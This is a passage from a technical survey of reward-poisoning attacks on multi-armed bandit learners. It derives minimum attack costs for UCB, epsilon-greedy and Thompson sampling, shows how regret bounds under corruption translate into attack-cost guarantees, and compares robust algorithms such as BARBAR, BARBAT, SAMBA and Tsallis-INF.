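where Δ is the target's gap. As long as n is a small enough share of t, β(n) is at most 2σ√(log t / n), which leaves at least nΔ + σ√(n log t). UCB plays every arm at least once, so the minimum cost is of order

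Δ + σ√(log T).

According to Zuo, if the total attack cost is below 0.22σ√(log T), the learner will, with probability at least 0.9, play the best arm in a fixed share of all rounds. The derivation of the constant 0.22 contains a subtraction error, but the error does not affect the order of the bound.

For the simulated problem with a gap of 1, σ = 0.1 and a million rounds, the bracketed expression gives a minimum of about 1.8, and the attack used 2.4. The lower bound holds even for an attacker who knows T in advance, while the exponential attack works for every T at once. Zuo suggests that the remaining log log T factor comes from the attacker not knowing the horizon.

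Attacking ε-greedy costs more as T grows. Suppose there are two arms and the learner explores each with probability c/t in round t. Over T rounds, with high probability, each arm gets between 0.5c log T and 2c log T random plays. In the last non-random round in which the learner plays the target, the best arm's altered average must be no higher than the target's. The attacker must therefore have cancelled the best arm's advantage over at least 0.5c log T plays. After an allowance for noise, this gives a minimum cost of

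c · Δ · log T / 6.

If the attack cost is lower, the learner plays the best arm in more than a quarter of the rounds with probability at least 0.8. Jun and colleagues' attack has a cost of the same order in T as this threshold, so it is essentially optimal.

The difference comes from what triggers exploration. UCB explores an arm when, given the rewards so far, the arm could still be the best, so one very bad reward can stop it from exploring that arm for a long time. An ε-greedy learner explores on a fixed schedule, so it keeps trying an arm however bad the arm looks. Each try gives uncorrupted evidence in the arm's favour, which the attacker has to cancel.

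With c = 1, a gap of 1 and ten million rounds, ε-greedy tries the best arm at random about 16 times, so the attacker must remove roughly 16 units of reward. Each tenfold increase in the number of rounds adds another 2.3 units. Against UCB with σ = 0.1, the single alteration of 2.4 would remain effective for about ten billion rounds in a typical run.

A learner with a small c can still take less corruption to attack over a short run. But c must be large enough for the learner to find the best arm when nobody attacks. Under the schedule K/(d²t), where d must lie below the smallest gap, c is 1/d². Preparing for gaps of 0.1 instead of 1 therefore multiplies both the learner's random plays and the number the attacker has to cancel by a hundred.

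In the earlier version of the paper, Zuo suggested that UCB was perhaps the easiest algorithm to exploit, in contrast to randomised ones such as ε-greedy. The later Thompson sampling result shows that randomness alone does not greatly increase the amount of corruption an attacker needs. Thompson sampling randomises in every round, but the chance that it plays an arm depends on the arm's average observed reward, which the attacker can lower.

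The minimum cost for Thompson sampling is also of order Δ + √(log T), and the proof shows how the learner recovers from an attack that is slightly too weak. Suppose the attack cost is at most Δ + 0.1√(log T). The learner then still plays the best arm with probability above T^(−0.1) in each round, so with high probability it plays that arm at least T^0.8 times between rounds T/5 and T/2. The corruption barely affects the arm's average reward over so many plays, and in the second half of the run the learner plays the arm with probability above 0.4 in every round.

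### When rewards have limits

The √(log T) costs hold only if the attacker can change a reward by any amount. In the simulation with a gap of 1 and σ = 0.1, the attacker had to change a reward from about 1 to about −1.4. Over longer horizons, the largest change has to grow like √(log T).

If all rewards must lie between 0 and 1, no attacker can push two arms' averages more than 1 apart. Rangi and colleagues used this to prove that UCB never stops playing any arm. Their version adds a bonus of √(8 log t / n) to the average of an arm played n times, and this bonus is above 2.8 for any arm with fewer than log(t/2) plays. That is larger than any possible difference in averages, so for large enough t, UCB plays every arm at least log(t/2) times by round t, whatever rewards it receives. On the news site, every article would get at least 13 showings in the first million visits, even if an attacker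 erased all of its clicks.

This is why taking over UCB with bounded rewards requires corruption of order log T. Over that many plays, any smaller order of corruption shifts the average by a vanishing amount, and the learner still finds the best arm. The corruption required therefore grows at the same rate for UCB as for ε-greedy. UCB requires a smaller order of corruption than ε-greedy only when the attacker can change rewards without limit.

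### One proof for each algorithm

Each of these lower bounds comes from working out what the altered averages must have been for one algorithm's selection rule to pick the target. None uses a bound on regret under corruption. The argument doesn't cover learners with a different rule, and even a small change to the algorithm requires a new proof.

Changing the rule can also make a learner much harder to attack. Xu, Wang and Singh (2024), in *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks*, kept the random draws but replaced the distributions behind them with ones that altered rewards are less likely to shift. They proved near-optimal regret under any attack strategy, whether or not the learner knows the attacker's budget. The √(log T) attack cost therefore applies to the standard version of Thompson sampling, and a site can raise it without giving up the basic method.

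## How a regret bound becomes a minimum attack cost

If a learner has a proven bound on its regret under corruption, that bound directly implies a minimum attack cost, regardless of the form of the attack or the rule the learner uses to choose arms.

### The inversion

Suppose that against any attacker whose total corruption never exceeds C, the learner's regret is at most A + B·C with probability at least 1 − δ. A is the part of the bound that remains when nobody attacks, and B is the extra regret that each unit of corruption can cause. Now take an attack that causes regret of at least D with probability greater than δ. The most that this attack ever spends is then at least

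(D − A) / B.

The proof takes three steps.

1. Let C be the most that the attack spends on any run. By the guarantee, regret is at most A + B·C with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. Regret is at least D with probability greater than δ. The two probabilities add up to more than 1, so on some runs both statements are true.
3. On such a run, D ≤ A + B·C, and therefore C ≥ (D − A)/B.

The argument uses only the learner's regret guarantee, so the minimum attack cost applies only to the kind of adversary that the guarantee covers, with corruption measured in the same way. For example, a regret bound proved only against weak adversaries doesn't give a minimum cost for attacks by stronger ones.

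As stated, the proposition concerns only the run with the most corruption, so an attack might succeed with little corruption nearly every time and use a large amount once in a thousand runs. A bound in the realised C, the amount of corruption actually used in a given run, rules this out. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) states its main theorem in this form. With probability at least 1 − δ, a run satisfies the bound for its own C, so the runs that reach damage D with corruption below (D − A)/B have a total probability of at most δ. If δ is 5% and the attack succeeds on 95% of runs, at least 90% of runs require corruption of (D − A)/B or more.

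A bound for a fixed budget leads to the same conclusion. For any limit below (D − A)/B, the attacker could follow the original plan but stop just before the total would exceed the limit. The guarantee covers this shortened attack, so it reaches D with probability at most δ. Runs of the original attack that stay within the limit are unchanged, so the original attack also has probability at most δ of reaching D within the limit.

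To bound the expected regret, Gupta and colleagues set δ to 1/T. The high-probability bound then fails with probability at most 1/T, and a run can lose at most T, so these failures add at most 1 to the expected regret. The expected regret is therefore at most A + B·E[C], for a slightly larger A, and an attack with expected damage D must have an expected cost of at least (D − A)/B.

### Four forms of bound

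Bounds differ in how C enters them, and this affects the minimum cost far more than the size of A does. The table uses an example with ten arms, a million rounds and a gap of 0.2 for each of the nine inferior arms, and sets every constant factor to 1. A learner that never plays the best arm loses 200,000 in this example, which we take as the damage D.

| Form | Regret bound | Minimum cost of damage D | Bound when C = 0 | Minimum cost here |
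|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | A + KC | (D − A)/K | 8,600 | 19,000 |
| Square-root | √(KT(log T + C)) | D²/(KT) − log T | 11,800 | 4,000 |
| Quadratic | A + KC² | √((D − A)/K) | 3,200 | 140 |
| Multiplicative | A(1 + KC) | (D/A − 1)/K | 8,600 | 2 |

Gupta and colleagues proved the linear form. Its A is (log T)² times the sum of 1/Δ over the inferior arms, which is 13.8² × 45. Wang and colleagues proved the square-root form and the quadratic form, which has A = √(KT). Lykouris and colleagues proved the multiplicative form. Some of these bounds cover weak adversaries and others cover strong ones, so the last column compares the forms of the bounds but does not rank the algorithms.

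The quadratic bound has the lowest clean regret of the four, but its minimum cost is less than a hundredth of the linear bound's. Under the multiplicative bound, each unit of corruption may add K times the clean regret, or about 86,000, so a little over two units could account for all the damage. Without the factor K, the bound would be A(1 + C), and the minimum cost would still be only 22.

The order of the rows also depends on the horizon. When the damage is a fixed share of T, the minimum cost grows in proportion to T for the linear and square-root forms, and like √T for the quadratic form. For the multiplicative form, it grows like T/(log T)², which is nearly proportional to T, but it starts very low. At a trillion rounds it is about 580,000, compared with about 140,000 for the quadratic form. An attacker might therefore succeed at sublinear cost against a learner with only a quadratic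 guarantee.

The quadratic bound has to be inverted run by run, because inverting it at the average damage can overstate the minimum average cost. Suppose the attacker poisons one run in ten, at a cost of 140. The bound allows damage of 200,000 on that run, so the average damage across all runs could be 20,000 at an average cost of 14. Inverting the bound at damage 20,000 would give a minimum cost of 41. The linear bound gives the same answer either way.

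### Regret on altered rewards

All of this assumes that the bound limits regret on the true rewards. Many theorems bound regret on the altered rewards instead, and inverting those bounds directly can give absurd results.

Gupta and colleagues describe an extreme case. One arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, but in each round the attacker swaps the two rewards with probability one half. Both arms then look like fair coins, so the learner's regret on the altered rewards is close to zero. But the learner can only guess which arm is better, so over a million rounds its regret on the original rewards is about 500,000. The attack cost is also about 500,000.

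Exp3, the standard learner for adversarial rewards, has a regret bound of order √T that does not depend on C. This bound applies to regret on the altered rewards, so it does not rule out serious damage on the original ones. In the example, Exp3 satisfies the bound because equally large gains in the swapped rounds cancel its large losses in the unaltered rounds, but those gains exist only in the altered rewards.

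Altering the rewards can lower the best arm's total by at most C and raise the learner's total by at most C. Regret measured with the altered rewards therefore differs from regret measured with the original rewards by at most 2C, as Ito (2021) points out in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*. Anyone inverting a bound on regret measured with the altered rewards should first add 2C to it.

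Adding 2C greatly lowers the minimum cost implied by a square-root bound. Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, proved that against a weak adversary their algorithm's regret on altered rewards is of order R + √(RC), where R is the sum of log T/Δ over the inferior arms. In the worked example, R is about 620. Solving R + √(RC) = 200,000 gives a minimum cost of about 64 million, which is impossible, because changing each reward by at most 1 for a million rounds gives a total of at most a million. With 2C added, the minimum is about 96,000.

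(Wang and colleagues' square-root bound needs no such correction, since it already concerns true rewards.)

Since √(RC) is at most the average of R and C, Zimmert and Seldin's bound gives a linear bound of order R + C on true rewards. Ito made this comparison for the experts problem, in which the learner sees the rewards of all N options after every round. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020) had already proved that the best possible regret on true rewards in this problem is of order log N/Δ + C. Ito's bound on altered rewards replaces C with √(C log N/Δ). It is the stronger theorem because it implies the linear bound but not vice versa. However, it does not raise the order of the minimum attack cost, because no learner can avoid true regret of order C. Lykouris and colleagues show this with two arms whose gap is 1. If an attacker makes the arms look identical for the first C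 rounds, the learner has to guess and loses C/2 on average.

Ito's criterion for whether to measure regret with the altered or the true rewards is whether the attacker changes the outcomes themselves or only what the learner observes. Building work next to a restaurant spoils the diner's evening, so the altered rewards are the right measure. The true rewards are the right measure when a news site receives fake clicks, because those clicks bring the site nothing.

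Adding 2C does not extend a weak-adversary bound to strong adversaries. Ma and Zhou's attack makes Exp3 play an inferior arm in almost every round at a sublinear cost. If that arm has a fixed gap, the learner's regret is proportional to T, so Exp3's bound plus 2C would give a minimum cost proportional to T. That minimum holds for a weak attacker, whose cost includes changes to arms that Exp3 does not play. The cost of Ma and Zhou's attack includes only changes to the arm that Exp3 plays, so the two results are compatible.

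### Where the minimum cost is zero or uninformative

If D is less than A, the formula gives a negative number. For example, a linear bound with A = 8,600 allows the learner to lose 5,000 clicks without any attack, so it proves no minimum for an attacker who wants to cause a loss of that size.

This is a serious limitation when the attacker wants to promote an arm, because promotion need not cause much regret. With ten arms and a million rounds, playing a target with a gap of 0.001 in every round causes a regret of only 1,000, well below even the √(KT) of 3,200. A bound with that clean term gives a positive minimum cost only for targets with gaps above about 0.003. The actual minimum cost of promoting a nearly optimal arm may also be low, since the attacker has only a small true lead to overcome. Ma and Zhou left open how to defend against an attacker who aims to promote an arm rather than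 cause regret.

Constant factors can also make a bound useless at realistic horizons. Gupta and colleagues' algorithm works in epochs, and in the first it plays each arm about

λ = 1024 · log(8K · log₂T / δ)

times, which is about 10,600 in the worked example with δ = 0.05. In later epochs it plays an arm λ divided by the square of its estimated gap, but it does not let that estimate fall below 1/2 in the second epoch or 1/4 in the third. Since the true gaps are 0.2, all ten arms stay at these lower limits and the algorithm plays them equally often. The first two epochs take about 530,000 rounds and the third would take 1.7 million. When the million rounds end, the algorithm is still choosing uniformly at random, and it has lost 180,000 with no attacker present. With the constants used in the proof, the clean term falls below the largest possible loss only after about 200 billion rounds.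 The minimum cost of 19,000 in the table therefore describes the form of the bound and protects nobody at this horizon.

Zimmert and Seldin's constants are much smaller. Including all of them and adding 2C lowers the minimum attack cost for 200,000 in expected damage only from 96,000 to about 87,000. Their theorem requires a unique best arm. It bounds only expected regret, so an attack could still occasionally do this much damage below the minimum.

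### Bounds for a known budget

Some learners need to know the attacker's budget in advance, so their regret bound depends on the budget the operator enters, not on what the attacker spends. If the entered budget is C₀ and the bound is A + K·C₀, an attacker who causes more damage than this must spend more than C₀. The bound gives no higher minimum, however large the damage. Wang and colleagues note that their known-budget algorithms may suffer regret proportional to T once an attack exceeds the entered budget. The learner in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* also takes C as an input.

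The operator cannot simply enter a very large number. One of Wang and colleagues' algorithms drops an arm when its average falls behind the leader's by more than

2 · ( √(log(2KT/δ) / n) + C₀/n ),

where n is the number of times it has played the arm. The second term allows for the possibility that the attacker spent the whole budget on that arm. With C₀ = 19,000, the term 2C₀/n is still 0.38 after 100,000 plays of each arm, which is as many as ten arms can get in a million rounds. The gap is only 0.2, so the algorithm never drops anything and loses 180,000 without an attack. With C₀ = 1,000 it drops the inferior arms after about 17,000 plays each and loses about 30,000. The operator is then paying 30,000 in clean regret for protection against attackers who spend up to 1,000.

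### Proved minimum and true minimum

Inverting a regret bound gives only a lower limit on the attack cost, and the true minimum may be far higher if the regret analysis is loose. The figure of 2 for the multiplicative bound therefore does not mean that two altered rewards would ruin the learner. For learners with logarithmic clean regret, Lykouris and colleagues' lower bound shows that some attacks of size C cause regret of order C, whereas their upper bound allows regret of about 86,000 per unit of corruption in the worked example. Only an actual attack can show how much of the gap between the two bounds an attacker can exploit.

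For Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm, a simple attack comes close to the proved minimum. Suppose the rewards are continuous and stay away from 0 and 1, and the arms differ only in their means. In every round, a weak attacker lowers the best arm's reward by 0.1 and raises all the others by 0.1. The ten arms then look identical, and because the algorithm treats arms symmetrically, it plays the best one a tenth of the time on average. The expected loss is 180,000. The largest change in each round is 0.1, so the attack has a total cost of 100,000. Inverting the regret bound with its actual constants gives a minimum of about 77,000 for the same damage, so the true minimum lies between about 77,000 and 100,000.

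Gupta and colleagues checked their linear bound in a similar way. In their example, the best arm has reward 1 and the others have reward 0, and the attacker sets the best arm's reward to 0 for one entire late epoch, using a total corruption of C. The algorithm bases its estimates only on the epoch just finished, so its estimates are now the same for every arm. The next epoch is about K times as long and contains about C plays of each arm, which adds roughly (K − 1)C to the regret. A better analysis of this algorithm therefore could not remove the factor K, and over long horizons the minimum attack cost for damage D is of order D/K.

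Some attacks also match minimums that are not derived from regret bounds. Zuo's attack on UCB nearly does, and *Beyond Reward Suppression* gives a closer match for an attacker who adds fake records before UCB starts. When the target's mean is close to the lowest possible reward, the paper's upper and lower bounds on the number of fake records match, including the leading constant.

Wang and colleagues proved that, against every bandit algorithm, a strong adversary with budget C has some attack that causes regret of order KC, provided that T is larger than KC. No learner can therefore guarantee, across all bandit problems, that a strong adversary will need a budget of more than order D/K to cause damage D.

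## What an attacker must pay when changes are fixed before the choice

A weak attacker must fix each round's changes before the learner draws its arm. To copy the strong attacks against a learner that randomises, it would need total corruption proportional to T. It can avoid most of that corruption by attacking only the early rounds, because standard learners base their later decisions mainly on early observations.

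### Corrupting only the early rounds

Arm elimination is especially vulnerable because it never brings back an arm it has dropped. Lykouris and colleagues point out that corrupting roughly the first log T rounds can make it drop the best arm. On the news site, suppose the attacker erases every click on Article A, so its average is zero. With intervals of width √(2 log T / n), the top of A's interval falls below the bottom of B's after about 2,760 showings of each article. By then the attacker has erased about 830 clicks. The site never shows A again and loses nearly 100,000 clicks over a million visits. Because the algorithm shows the articles in a fixed order, the weak attacker knows when A is due and corrupts only those rounds.

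*Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Xu, Bhuvesh and Abernethy, 2021) extends this idea to learners that randomise. The attack has three phases, and the attacker never finds out which arms the learner plays.

1. For C₁ rounds, the attacker sets every arm's reward to 0.
2. For the next C₂ rounds, the attacker sets the target's reward to 1 and every other reward to 0.
3. The attacker stops.

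The attacker spoils the target's rewards along with the others so that all arms look equally bad and the learner keeps playing all of them. The best arm then collects enough zeros to keep its average low for the rest of the run. If only the best arm looked bad, the learner would soon stop playing it, and a few uncorrupted rewards later on could raise an average based on so few plays.

For a version of UCB with a bonus of √(log T / n), the numbers are easy to work out. Let μ be the target's true mean and let C₁ be K log T / μ². During the first phase UCB plays the arms in turn, so each gets log T / μ² plays and ends with an average of 0 and a bonus of μ. A second phase of C₁ · μ/(1 − μ) rounds lifts the target's average to at least μ. From then on, with probability at least 1 − 1/T, the target's average plus its bonus stays above μ, while the other arms' scores never exceed μ because UCB does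 not return to them. The attacker has altered at most

K log T / (μ²(1 − μ))

rounds. With Article C as the target, this is about 4,600 rounds out of a million, and the site shows A and B fewer than 2,800 times between them.

The same attack works against Thompson sampling with corruption of the same order. Attacking an ε-greedy learner takes more corruption, roughly in proportion to the number of random plays it makes. Xu and colleagues simulated two arms with means of 0.9 and 0.8 over 50,000 rounds, corrupting 100 rounds against UCB and Thompson sampling and 300 against ε-greedy. After the first phase, the learners hardly ever played the better arm, except when ε-greedy explored at random.

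They also proved a result about mean-based algorithms, their term for algorithms that choose arms using only each arm's average reward and number of plays. An arm's chance of selection must not fall when its average rises, and an arm whose average trails the leader's must not become more likely to be chosen as its number of plays grows. For every such algorithm with sublinear clean regret, there is a problem on which an attacker can cause regret proportional to T by corrupting a vanishing share of the rounds.

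The attack in the proof works because the learner does well on uncorrupted problems. Such a learner must settle on an arm that gives reward 1 when the other gives 0, so it plays the target many times in the second phase. It must also rarely play an arm whose average is μ/4 when another's is μ/2. The attacker makes the first phase long enough that the best arm's average would stay below μ/4 even after many uncorrupted plays, so the learner doesn't play that arm that many times.

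The learner is vulnerable because it gives old rewards as much weight as new ones. Gupta and colleagues describe a simple remedy for an attacker who corrupts only the first C rounds, where C is unknown. The learner runs arm elimination and restarts it at rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The first restart after the corruption ends comes before round 2C, so the attack adds regret of order C at most. But an attacker who knows the schedule can corrupt the beginning of every run instead. Misleading each run takes corruption of order log T, and there are about log T runs, so the total corruption needed is only of order (log T)².

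### How random choice dilutes corruption

A better defence is to keep the attacker from knowing which rewards the learner will see. Suppose that over N rounds the learner plays an arm with a fixed probability p, and the attacker changes that arm's rewards by a total of C. Each change reaches the learner with probability p, so the arm absorbs about pC. The learner averages over about pN plays, so the average shifts by

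pC / (pN) = C/N.

The probability cancels, so an arm the learner plays rarely is no easier to distort than one it plays often. If the learner played the arm on a schedule the attacker could predict, the attacker could put all of C into those pN plays and shift the arm's average by C/(pN). For an arm played 1,000 times in 100,000 rounds, 500 units of corruption would move its average by 0.5 on a predictable schedule and by about 0.005 on a random one.

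The attacker may get lucky and may adapt to the plays so far, but Gupta and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the shift is still at most 2C/N plus an amount comparable to ordinary sampling error.

### Fast and slow copies of arm elimination

Lykouris and colleagues applied this idea to whole copies of an algorithm. If the operator knows C, the learner runs a slow copy and a fast copy of arm elimination, each with its own averages, counts and list of dropped arms. In each round it uses the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise.

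The slow copy receives about one unit of corruption on average, however large C is. With probability at least 1 − δ, it receives no more than log(1/δ) + 3 while it is still testing arms, which is about 6 for δ = 0.05. Slightly wider confidence intervals are enough to allow for this much corruption, so the slow copy is very unlikely to drop the best arm. The fast copy has ordinary intervals, so corruption can make it drop the best arm. Whenever the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy drops it too. If the fast copy has no arms left, the learner plays one that the slow copy has not dropped.

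The regret bound follows from how long a bad arm can survive in the fast copy.

1. The slow copy drops an arm with gap Δ after order log(KT/δ)/Δ² plays of it.
2. The slow copy shares its plays among up to K arms, so it needs up to K times as many turns.
3. It gets one turn in every C rounds, so those turns take about KC · log(KT/δ)/Δ² rounds.
4. The fast copy may play the bad arm in all of those rounds, losing Δ each time.

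The regret from that arm is therefore of order KC · log(KT/δ)/Δ, with one more logarithm if the bound must hold with high probability. Without an attack, the learner's regret has the same order as UCB's.

If C is unknown, the learner prepares for every possible value. It runs about log₂ T copies, or 20 for a million rounds, and uses layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), giving the leftover probability to layer 1. Any layer with 2^ℓ above C sees only about a constant amount of corruption on average. When a layer drops an arm, all faster layers drop it as well. The fastest layer reliable enough for the actual C therefore corrects the ones below it, without the learner ever finding out which layer that is. With probability at least 1 − δ, regret is at most of order

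sum over inferior arms a of [KC · log(KT/δ) + log T] · log(KT/δ) / Δ(a).

If we ignore the clean term, an attacker needs total corruption of at least order D / (K · log²(KT/δ) · S) to cause damage D, where S is the sum of 1/Δ over the inferior arms. For two arms with a gap of 0.2, a million rounds, δ = 0.05 and all constants set to 1, the lower bound for causing damage of 100,000 is only about 32 units of corruption.

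That figure understates the algorithm's resistance. With the interval widths Lykouris and colleagues chose, even layer 1 can't drop an arm until each arm has been played about 160 times, because until then the two intervals together are wider than the range of possible rewards. Thirty-two altered rewards among 160 could roughly cancel the gap, but they couldn't make the worse arm look better by the margin required for elimination.

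Lykouris and colleagues also gave a finer version in which the regret from each inferior arm depends only on the corruption of that arm or of the best arm, whichever is larger. Changing Article C's clicks therefore doesn't help an attacker make this learner show B.

### BARBAR: demotion without elimination

C multiplies the clean regret because a wrong elimination in a fast layer lasts until a slower layer corrects it, which takes longer when C is large. Gupta and colleagues avoided this by never eliminating an arm. Their algorithm, BARBAR (from "Bad Arms get Recourse"), divides the run into epochs and keeps an estimate of each arm's gap, starting at 1.

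1. It plans n(a) = λ / (estimated gap of a)² plays for each arm a, where λ is a fixed number. The epoch's length N is the sum of these plans.
2. In each round of the epoch, it plays arm a with probability n(a)/N.
3. At the end, it computes each arm's average reward from this epoch alone. It subtracts a sixteenth of each arm's old gap estimate from that arm's average and takes the highest result as its benchmark.
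4. An arm's new gap estimate is the benchmark minus the arm's average, or 2^(−m) if that is larger.

An arm that looks bad still gets about λ plays per epoch. If the attacker makes the best arm look worthless in one epoch, the learner still plays that arm enough in the next epoch to discover the mistake. Since the choices within an epoch are random and their probabilities are fixed in advance, corruption C in an epoch of length N shifts each arm's average by at most about 2C/N.

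To see what this costs, take an inferior arm with gap Δ. For the learner to play it far too often in the next epoch, the shift must have been at least a fixed fraction of Δ, so Δ is at most a constant times C/N. The next epoch gives the arm at most a constant times N plays. Multiplying the two, the arm adds regret of order C. Some of the error carries over, because each benchmark depends on the previous gap estimates, but its effect on the estimates shrinks by a factor of eight per epoch while the possible number of plays grows by a factor of four. The damage therefore halves each time, and the total over all later epochs is still of order C. This can happen to every inferior arm at once, so with probability at least 1 − δ the regret is at most of order

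KC + sum over inferior arms a of (log T / Δ(a)) · log(K log T / δ).

Corruption now adds to the clean regret instead of multiplying it. By the inversion formula, an attacker needs corruption of at least order D/K to cause damage D when D is well above the clean regret.

As in the earlier ten-arm example, the clean term is a problem at realistic horizons. For K = 2, a million rounds and δ = 0.05, λ is about 8,970, so BARBAR plays each arm about 9,000 times in its first epoch. If the gap is 0.2, it plays the two arms equally often until round 377,000, and in the fourth epoch it still gives the worse arm almost a third of the plays. By the end its regret is about 77,000 with no attacker present, compared with 100,000 for choosing at random and a bound of about 550 from the UCB analysis. A smaller λ might well work in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

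### Removing the factor K

Lykouris and colleagues had shown that regret must grow at least in proportion to C, but Gupta and colleagues left open whether the factor of K in BARBAR's bound was also necessary. They could remove it, up to logarithmic factors, when the learner had extra information, such as C, the smallest gap or the best arm's mean.

*A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) traces the factor to BARBAR's epoch lengths. As in Gupta and colleagues' example from the previous section, an attacker who makes all arms look alike for one epoch can make the next epoch up to K times longer, and nearly all the extra rounds go to inferior arms.

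Their algorithm, BARBAT, fixes the length of epoch m at about Kλ · 4^(m−1), whatever the rewards. It plans plays for the other arms as BARBAR does and gives all the remaining rounds to the arm that had the highest average in the previous epoch. The obvious danger is that this arm may be the wrong one. But to put an arm with gap Δ in the lead, the attacker has to shift the averages by about Δ, which takes corruption of order Δ·N in an epoch of length N. The next epoch is less than five times as long, so playing the false leader throughout loses at most about 5Δ·N. The loss is again of order C, and there can be only one leader, so K does not multiply it. The expected regret is of order

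C + sum over inferior arms a of log T · log(KT) / Δ(a),

plus a term that does not depend on T. The learner does not need to know T either.

BARBAT's constants are smaller than BARBAR's, though still large. In the example with two arms and a gap of 0.2, the first epoch plays each arm about 2,800 times, and the learner's regret is about 46,000 over a million rounds without an attack.

Hu and Chen present BARBAT as the solution to Gupta and colleagues' open problem. Liu, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits*, list two earlier algorithms based on BARBAR whose bounds also lack the factor. One was designed for several cooperating learners, and the clean term in its bound is K log²T divided by the smallest gap. The other, CBARBAR, was designed for choosing combinations of arms, and its bound has the same order in C and T as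 BARBAT's.

Liu and colleagues analysed an existing algorithm called SAMBA, which stores only a probability for each arm. When the arm with the highest probability yields a reward, the other arms' probabilities shrink a little, and when another arm yields a reward, its own probability grows. The next probabilities depend only on the current ones and the latest reward, so SAMBA uses each corrupted reward only once. The learner needs a number of rounds proportional to the size of the corruption to undo its effect. The regret bound is of order K log T/Δ + C/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap, which is one logarithmic factor fewer than in the bounds for the BARBAR family.

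Liu and colleagues call this asymptotically optimal, which is true if the gap Δ is treated as a constant. But the division by Δ affects how much corruption an attacker needs. With a gap of 0.1, the bound allows ten units of regret per unit of corruption, as many as BARBAR's bound allows with ten arms. The operator must also keep the learning rate below Δ/(μ* − Δ), where μ* is the best mean, but normally knows neither Δ nor μ*.

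The guaranteed minimum corruption for a successful attack also depends on how often the learner can update. Hu and Chen adapted BARBAT to a setting in which the learner sees its rewards only at the end of each of M batches. Their regret bound contains C · T^(1/(M+3)) in place of C. With nine batches and a million rounds, the extra factor is about 3, so a site that rarely updates its ranking has a lower guaranteed minimum.

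### Tsallis-INF

Before most of this work, Zimmert and Seldin had reached a bound without the factor K by starting instead from algorithms for fully adversarial rewards. They showed that one of these, Tsallis-INF, also has logarithmic regret when rewards are random. Tsallis-INF works with losses (1 minus the reward) and keeps an estimated total loss L(a) for each arm a.

1. After playing arm a with probability w(a), the learner adds the observed loss divided by w(a) to L(a). The division makes up for the rounds in which it did not see that arm, so L(a) is correct on average.
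2. In round t it sets w(a) = 4 / (η · (L(a) − x))², with η = 2/√t, and chooses x so that the probabilities add up to 1.

If arm a falls behind by Δ per round, L(a) − x is eventually about Δt, and the formula gives w(a) ≈ 1/(Δ²t). Summing over T rounds gives about (log T)/Δ² plays of arm a, the same order as UCB, though the learner never computes a confidence interval or estimates a gap.

The analysis under corruption needs only two inequalities, which Masoudian and Seldin (2021), in *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits*, state in a general form. For any sequence of rewards, the regret on the altered rewards is at most the sum of B√(w(a)/t) over all rounds and inferior arms, for a constant B, plus a small remainder. It is also at least the regret on the true rewards minus 2C, and the true regret is the sum of Δ(a)·w(a). Doubling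 the upper bound and subtracting the lower one leaves

2B√(w(a)/t) − Δ(a)·w(a)

for each arm and round, plus 2C and twice the remainder. Whatever the probability w(a), this expression is never more than B²/(Δ(a)·t), and the sum of 1/t is about log T. So the altered regret is at most of order log T/Δ summed over the inferior arms, plus 2C. Combining the inequalities in other proportions gives the square-root bound from the previous section.

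Masoudian and Seldin sharpened that square-root bound for large C by replacing log T with the logarithm of a ratio that falls as C grows. This improves the bound by a factor of up to √(log T / log log T). Ito proved that when regret is measured on the altered rewards, the square-root dependence on C is the best possible up to a logarithmic factor. Neither result much changes the amount of corruption an attacker needs, because the additional 2C dominates when regret is measured on the true rewards.

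The constants are small enough for the bound to be useful in practice. With two arms, a gap of 0.2 and a million rounds, Zimmert and Seldin's theorem limits the expected clean regret to about 410. An attacker who wants to cause an expected loss of 100,000 needs corruption of at least about 44,000.

The same argument shows that the inequalities hold with C = 0 if all arms' means rise and fall together while the gaps stay fixed. A weak attacker who lowers every arm's mean by the same amount therefore gains nothing against Tsallis-INF. Zimmert and Seldin simulated an environment where the means shift together, and UCB and Thompson sampling had almost linear regret while Tsallis-INF's regret stayed logarithmic.

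The proof for Tsallis-INF assumes a unique best arm, although Zimmert and Seldin's experiments suggested that ties do no harm. According to Hu and Chen, a related 2024 algorithm by Jin and colleagues has a bound of the same order without this assumption. Liu and colleagues object that the learner has to solve for x in every round, and that the precision it needs may grow with T. This seems a minor problem for an ordinary bandit, since Zimmert and Seldin report that Newton's method needs very few iterations when started from the previous round's x. Hu and Chen raise the more serious objection that such methods are hard to extend to batches or several cooperating learners.

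The table compares the bounds on true rewards, leaving out constants and logarithms of K and 1/δ. S is again the sum of 1/Δ over the inferior arms.

| Learner | Regret bound | Minimum cost of large damage D | What the guarantee requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered elimination | (KC + 1) · S · log²T | D / (K · S · log²T) | T |
| BARBAR | KC + S · log T · log log T | D/K | T |
| BARBAT | C + S · log²T | D | Nothing in advance |
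| SAMBA | C/Δ + K log T/Δ | D · Δ | A learning rate suited to the gap |
| Tsallis-INF | C + S · log T | D | A unique best arm |

### Attacks that work on every learner

Against any learner, an attacker needs an amount of corruption at most proportional to D, because the attacker can always hide the difference between the arms. In Lykouris and colleagues' two-arm version of this attack, described earlier, the learner's regret is C/2 on average.

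Moving both arms towards each other is twice as effective as moving only one. Suppose the news site has only Articles A and C, with click rates of 30% and 10%. In one round in ten, chosen from those in which the visitor would click on A but not on C, the attacker transfers the click from A to C. Both articles then appear to have a click rate of 20%. Each transfer adds one unit of corruption, because only the largest change in a round counts for a weak attacker. Over 200,000 visits the total corruption is about 20,000, and a site that can only guess loses 20,000 clicks. A site that always showed A would lose nothing here, but it would lose 40,000 clicks if C were the better article and the attacker hid that in the same way. Averaged over the two cases, every learner loses 20,000 clicks. Gupta and colleagues note that knowing the total corruption in advance does not help against this kind of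 attack.

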